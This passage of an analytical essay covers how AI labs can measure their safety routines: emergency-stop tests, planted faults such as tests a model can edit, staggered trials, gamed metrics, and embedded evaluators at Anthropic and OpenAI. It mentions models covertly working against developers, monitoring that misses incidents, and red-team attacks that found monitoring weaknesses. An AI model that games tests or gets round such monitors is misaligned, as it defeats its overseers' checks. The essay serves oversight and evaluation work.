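For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 30 successes, the stop could still fail about 10 per cent of the time. The lab needs about 300 successes to bring this upper limit down to 1 per cent. One failure among 30 tests raises the limit to about 16 per cent.

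The tests must all be of the same system, so if engineers rewrite the stop software, they should start the count again.

Software can stop hundreds of small jobs automatically, so a lab can run 300 of these tests, but it cannot run 300 full drills with people. Twelve drills a year, even if all succeeded, could not rule out a failure rate above 20 per cent, so they are a poor way to measure the reliability of the machinery. They are still the only way to find out how long people take. The lab should publish the slowest time as well as the average, though 12 drills have a 28 per cent chance of including none of the slowest tenth of responses (0.9^12 ≈ 0.28).

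### Planting known faults

If reviewers find 24 faulty environments in a month, the count doesn't show whether they caught nearly all of them or only half. A lab can find out by planting faults of its own. Somebody outside the review team copies real environments, puts one fault in each copy and adds the copies to the ordinary review queue. The fault might be a test that the model can edit or a task that nobody can complete. That person keeps a secret list of the copies, and software removes them all before training, whether or not a reviewer noticed the fault.

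Suppose reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted faults, or 80 per cent, and also find 24 real ones. If they catch real faults at the same rate, there were about 24 / 0.80 = 30 real faults, and they missed about six. Because fifty is a small sample, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67 to 89 per cent, so they could have missed from 3 to 12.

Real faults are probably harder to find than planted ones, because people plant the kinds of fault they already know about. The estimate is therefore more likely to overstate than understate how well reviewers find real faults. The people planting faults can reduce this problem by copying faults from past incidents and by asking another team, or a different AI model, to invent new ones. Planting sparingly also helps, since reviewers who meet a fake every hour will look harder than usual.

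If an automatic monitor decides what the reviewers see, the lab should test the monitor and the reviewers separately, because managers could not tell from an overall catch rate which of them to improve.

Anthropic's search for past incidents shows how a check can miss things without anyone knowing. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the July scan of about 141,000 transcripts missed a set in which the model had also had internet access. Staff came across the set in August while assembling files for METR, the nonprofit evaluator. It contained a fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed since January.

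The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as severe.

The search found all four incidents, which is real but limited evidence that it works. A search that misses half of all incidents would still find four out of four about 6 per cent of the time. All four came from evaluations built by the same partner, so they can't show how well the search would find other kinds of incident. Hiding several dozen varied, invented transcripts among the real ones would have been a stronger test.

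### A staggered trial inside a lab

If fault counts improve after a lab adopts a routine, the routine may not be the cause, because labs change many things at once. A stepped-wedge trial, in which teams adopt the routine one after another in random order, can separate its effect from the general trend. This design suits AI labs because computers already record most of the work.

Suppose 12 teams build training environments. None of them uses the new approval checklist in the first month, and two more teams, chosen at random, start using it in each of the next six months. This gives 42 team-months without the checklist and 42 with it. If inspectors check 30 new environments per team each month, they will check 1,260 in each condition. This is about the number needed when environments share code, but this trial would need somewhat more because the analysis also has to estimate the trend over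 time.

Teams that share code should start the routine together, because otherwise one team's repairs reach another team that is still supposed to be waiting. Drawing lots for the starting order stops managers from putting the most troubled team first. That team's results would probably improve anyway through regression to the mean.

With only 12 teams, standard formulas may make the result look more certain than it is. The Norwegian surgical trial, with five specialties, had the same weakness. Analysts can instead recalculate the effect for the other starting orders that the lottery could have produced and count how often it is at least as large as the real one. If this happens less than 5 per cent of the time, chance is an unlikely explanation. Twelve teams starting in pairs have about 7.5 million possible orders, so analysts need to check only a random sample. Four teams starting one at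 a time have only 24 possible orders, so even the most striking result could arise by chance about 4 per cent of the time.

Some routines should not wait for a trial. Leaving a sandbox's connections unchecked for six months to provide a comparison group would be reckless. A trial makes more sense for routines of doubtful value, such as a spoken discussion before each run, a second reviewer for every environment, or monthly instead of quarterly drills.

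### Measures, and how people could game them

The lab should define its measures in writing before the first team starts, and give a copy to somebody outside the company. It should also name one as the main measure. If analysts test six independent measures at the 5 per cent level, a routine that has no effect still has a 26 per cent chance of appearing to change at least one of them (1 − 0.95^6).

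| Measure | How people could game it | How to make that harder |
|---|---|---|
| Steps done: share completed before launch | Tick boxes without looking, or fill them in afterwards | Use times from machine records and watch a random sample of launches |
| Faults caught: share of planted faults found | Learn what the fakes look like, or warn colleagues | Vary the faults and keep the list outside the team |
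| Time to stop: from the alert to the last output | Hold drills at quiet times on easy jobs | Choose times and jobs at random |
| False alarms: share of warnings that were wrong | Dismiss true warnings, or make the monitor less sensitive | Have somebody else review a sample of dismissals |
| Hours lost: staff and computing time | Record the time as ordinary work | Give it a separate accounting code from the first day |
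| Work moved elsewhere: share of computing outside the routine | Split a large run into small exempt ones, or rename it | Compare covered jobs with the total computing bill |

The false-alarm rate can mislead managers unless they also look at the share of planted faults caught, because a monitor that never raises an alarm has no false alarms.

A routine can look much more effective than it is if teams move work to where the routine doesn't apply. Suppose that faults fall from 10 to 5 per cent in the runs a checklist covers, but teams have moved a third of their work into small, exempt runs, where the rate is still 10 per cent. The overall rate is then about 6.7 per cent, so the checklist has cut faults by a third. Measuring only the covered runs would overstate this as a cut of half.

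The number of reported near misses is a poor measure of success because it depends on how willing people are to report. Suppose a lab has 40 near misses in a year and staff report ten of them. The next year it has 30, but staff now trust their managers more and report 18. Reports have risen by 80 per cent even though near misses have fallen by a quarter. A manager with a target for fewer reports could easily meet it by discouraging staff from reporting, which would undo the improvement.

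Machine records offer a partial solution. Software can count blocked connections, failed stops and monitors that were switched off, whether or not anyone reports them. The lab can then calculate what share of these events staff reported, and that share should rise.

### Who should check

The people who run a routine know it best and have the most to lose from a bad result. They can keep the daily records, but somebody with a different manager should plant the faults and choose when drills happen. An outside evaluator can then repeat a sample of the tests and publish the results.

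Evaluators used to spend much of their time on finished models. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is not enough, because how a company runs and supervises a model can matter as much as the model itself. Apollo's examples include whether a company's monitors cover every use of a model and how the company responds to concerning behaviour.

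An outsider still needs a definite claim to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because AI companies seldom make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could confirm or refute. She is right about the big questions, such as whether a model would try to escape human control, but operating routines are easier to check. For example, OpenAI gives a figure of 35 seconds to halt a job, which an outsider with access to the machines could time. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising evaluators' work around claims that they can verify or falsify, though it covers covert misbehaviour by models rather than operating routines.

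### METR at Anthropic

METR's review of 20 October examined Anthropic's argument that catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was unlikely as of July. The argument rested partly on Anthropic's working practices. The table of contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists monitoring during training and evaluations, sandboxing, code review and the review that a model must pass before staff use it.

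Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight", and they relied solely on the internal version of the company's report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing. It asked for changes that METR describes as minor, and none altered a conclusion.

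Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a serious criticism of a routine in use, though it came from reading about the monitoring, not testing it.

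Five days earlier, Anthropic had announced a much closer arrangement. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) says that a METR team is receiving "employee-like access" and will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), says that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. The company encourages employees to share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues.

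Anthropic gave up its veto for this arrangement. It can still require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted.

Redaction can still keep important evidence out of a published assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the one it had announced in October, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions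 and a table describing what it could and couldn't discuss.

The second, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

The resident team's remit seems to include operating routines. Amodei pledged in September that embedded evaluators would verify that safety practices were followed, report incidents and help assess training processes. According to the Ukrainian report, METR will assess Anthropic's practices, risks and incidents. However, none of the three reviews from October and November was intended to test a checklist, a drill or a stop.

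Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small and has no authority that Anthropic could not take away. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

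The complaint about authority is correct, since METR can publish a criticism but cannot order Anthropic to stop a run. The complaint about independence fits less well with METR's conduct, because METR called the risk report inadequate when Anthropic could have blocked the review. Personal ties also matter less when an evaluator measures something simple. A friendly evaluator might be generous about whether a model is aligned, but has less room to be generous about whether a job stopped within a minute, and a second evaluator can repeat that test.

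### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a limited subject:

| Assessor | Subject | Closest link to operating routines |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers | Whether safeguards would detect it |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Finding faults in training runs |
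| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run | A planned assessment of monitors |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment evaluations after training | How well the evaluations capture bad behaviour |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit. In the run it chose, METR can set its own priorities and examine saved copies of the model, records of the model's behaviour and the monitoring results. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of them.

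The assessors' access depends on what each assessment requires and can include source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised on 12 September.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what it learned by talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

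This last rule could make working habits harder to study. An engineer might tell an assessor that everybody fills in the checklist after launch, but the assessor could not publish this unless the company confirmed it or other evidence supported it. Automatic records of when staff completed each step would give the assessor independent evidence.

OpenAI's programme covers monitoring, but the published plans do not include checking whether staff answer alerts at night or whether they can stop a job. This gap is surprising after the failed stop in September. An assessor already on site could run these checks with little extra work by choosing the hour of a drill, holding the list of planted faults and reading the times directly from the machines. The company would also have little excuse for redacting the results, because knowing that 298 of 300 stops worked would not help a rival train a better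 model.

Outsiders have already run similar tests on monitors. METR reported in March that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. In October it reported that another staff member, working with someone from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring and also found new weaknesses. If the same people repeated their attacks after the repairs, and tried some new ones, each company would have a before-and-after measurement made by outsiders.
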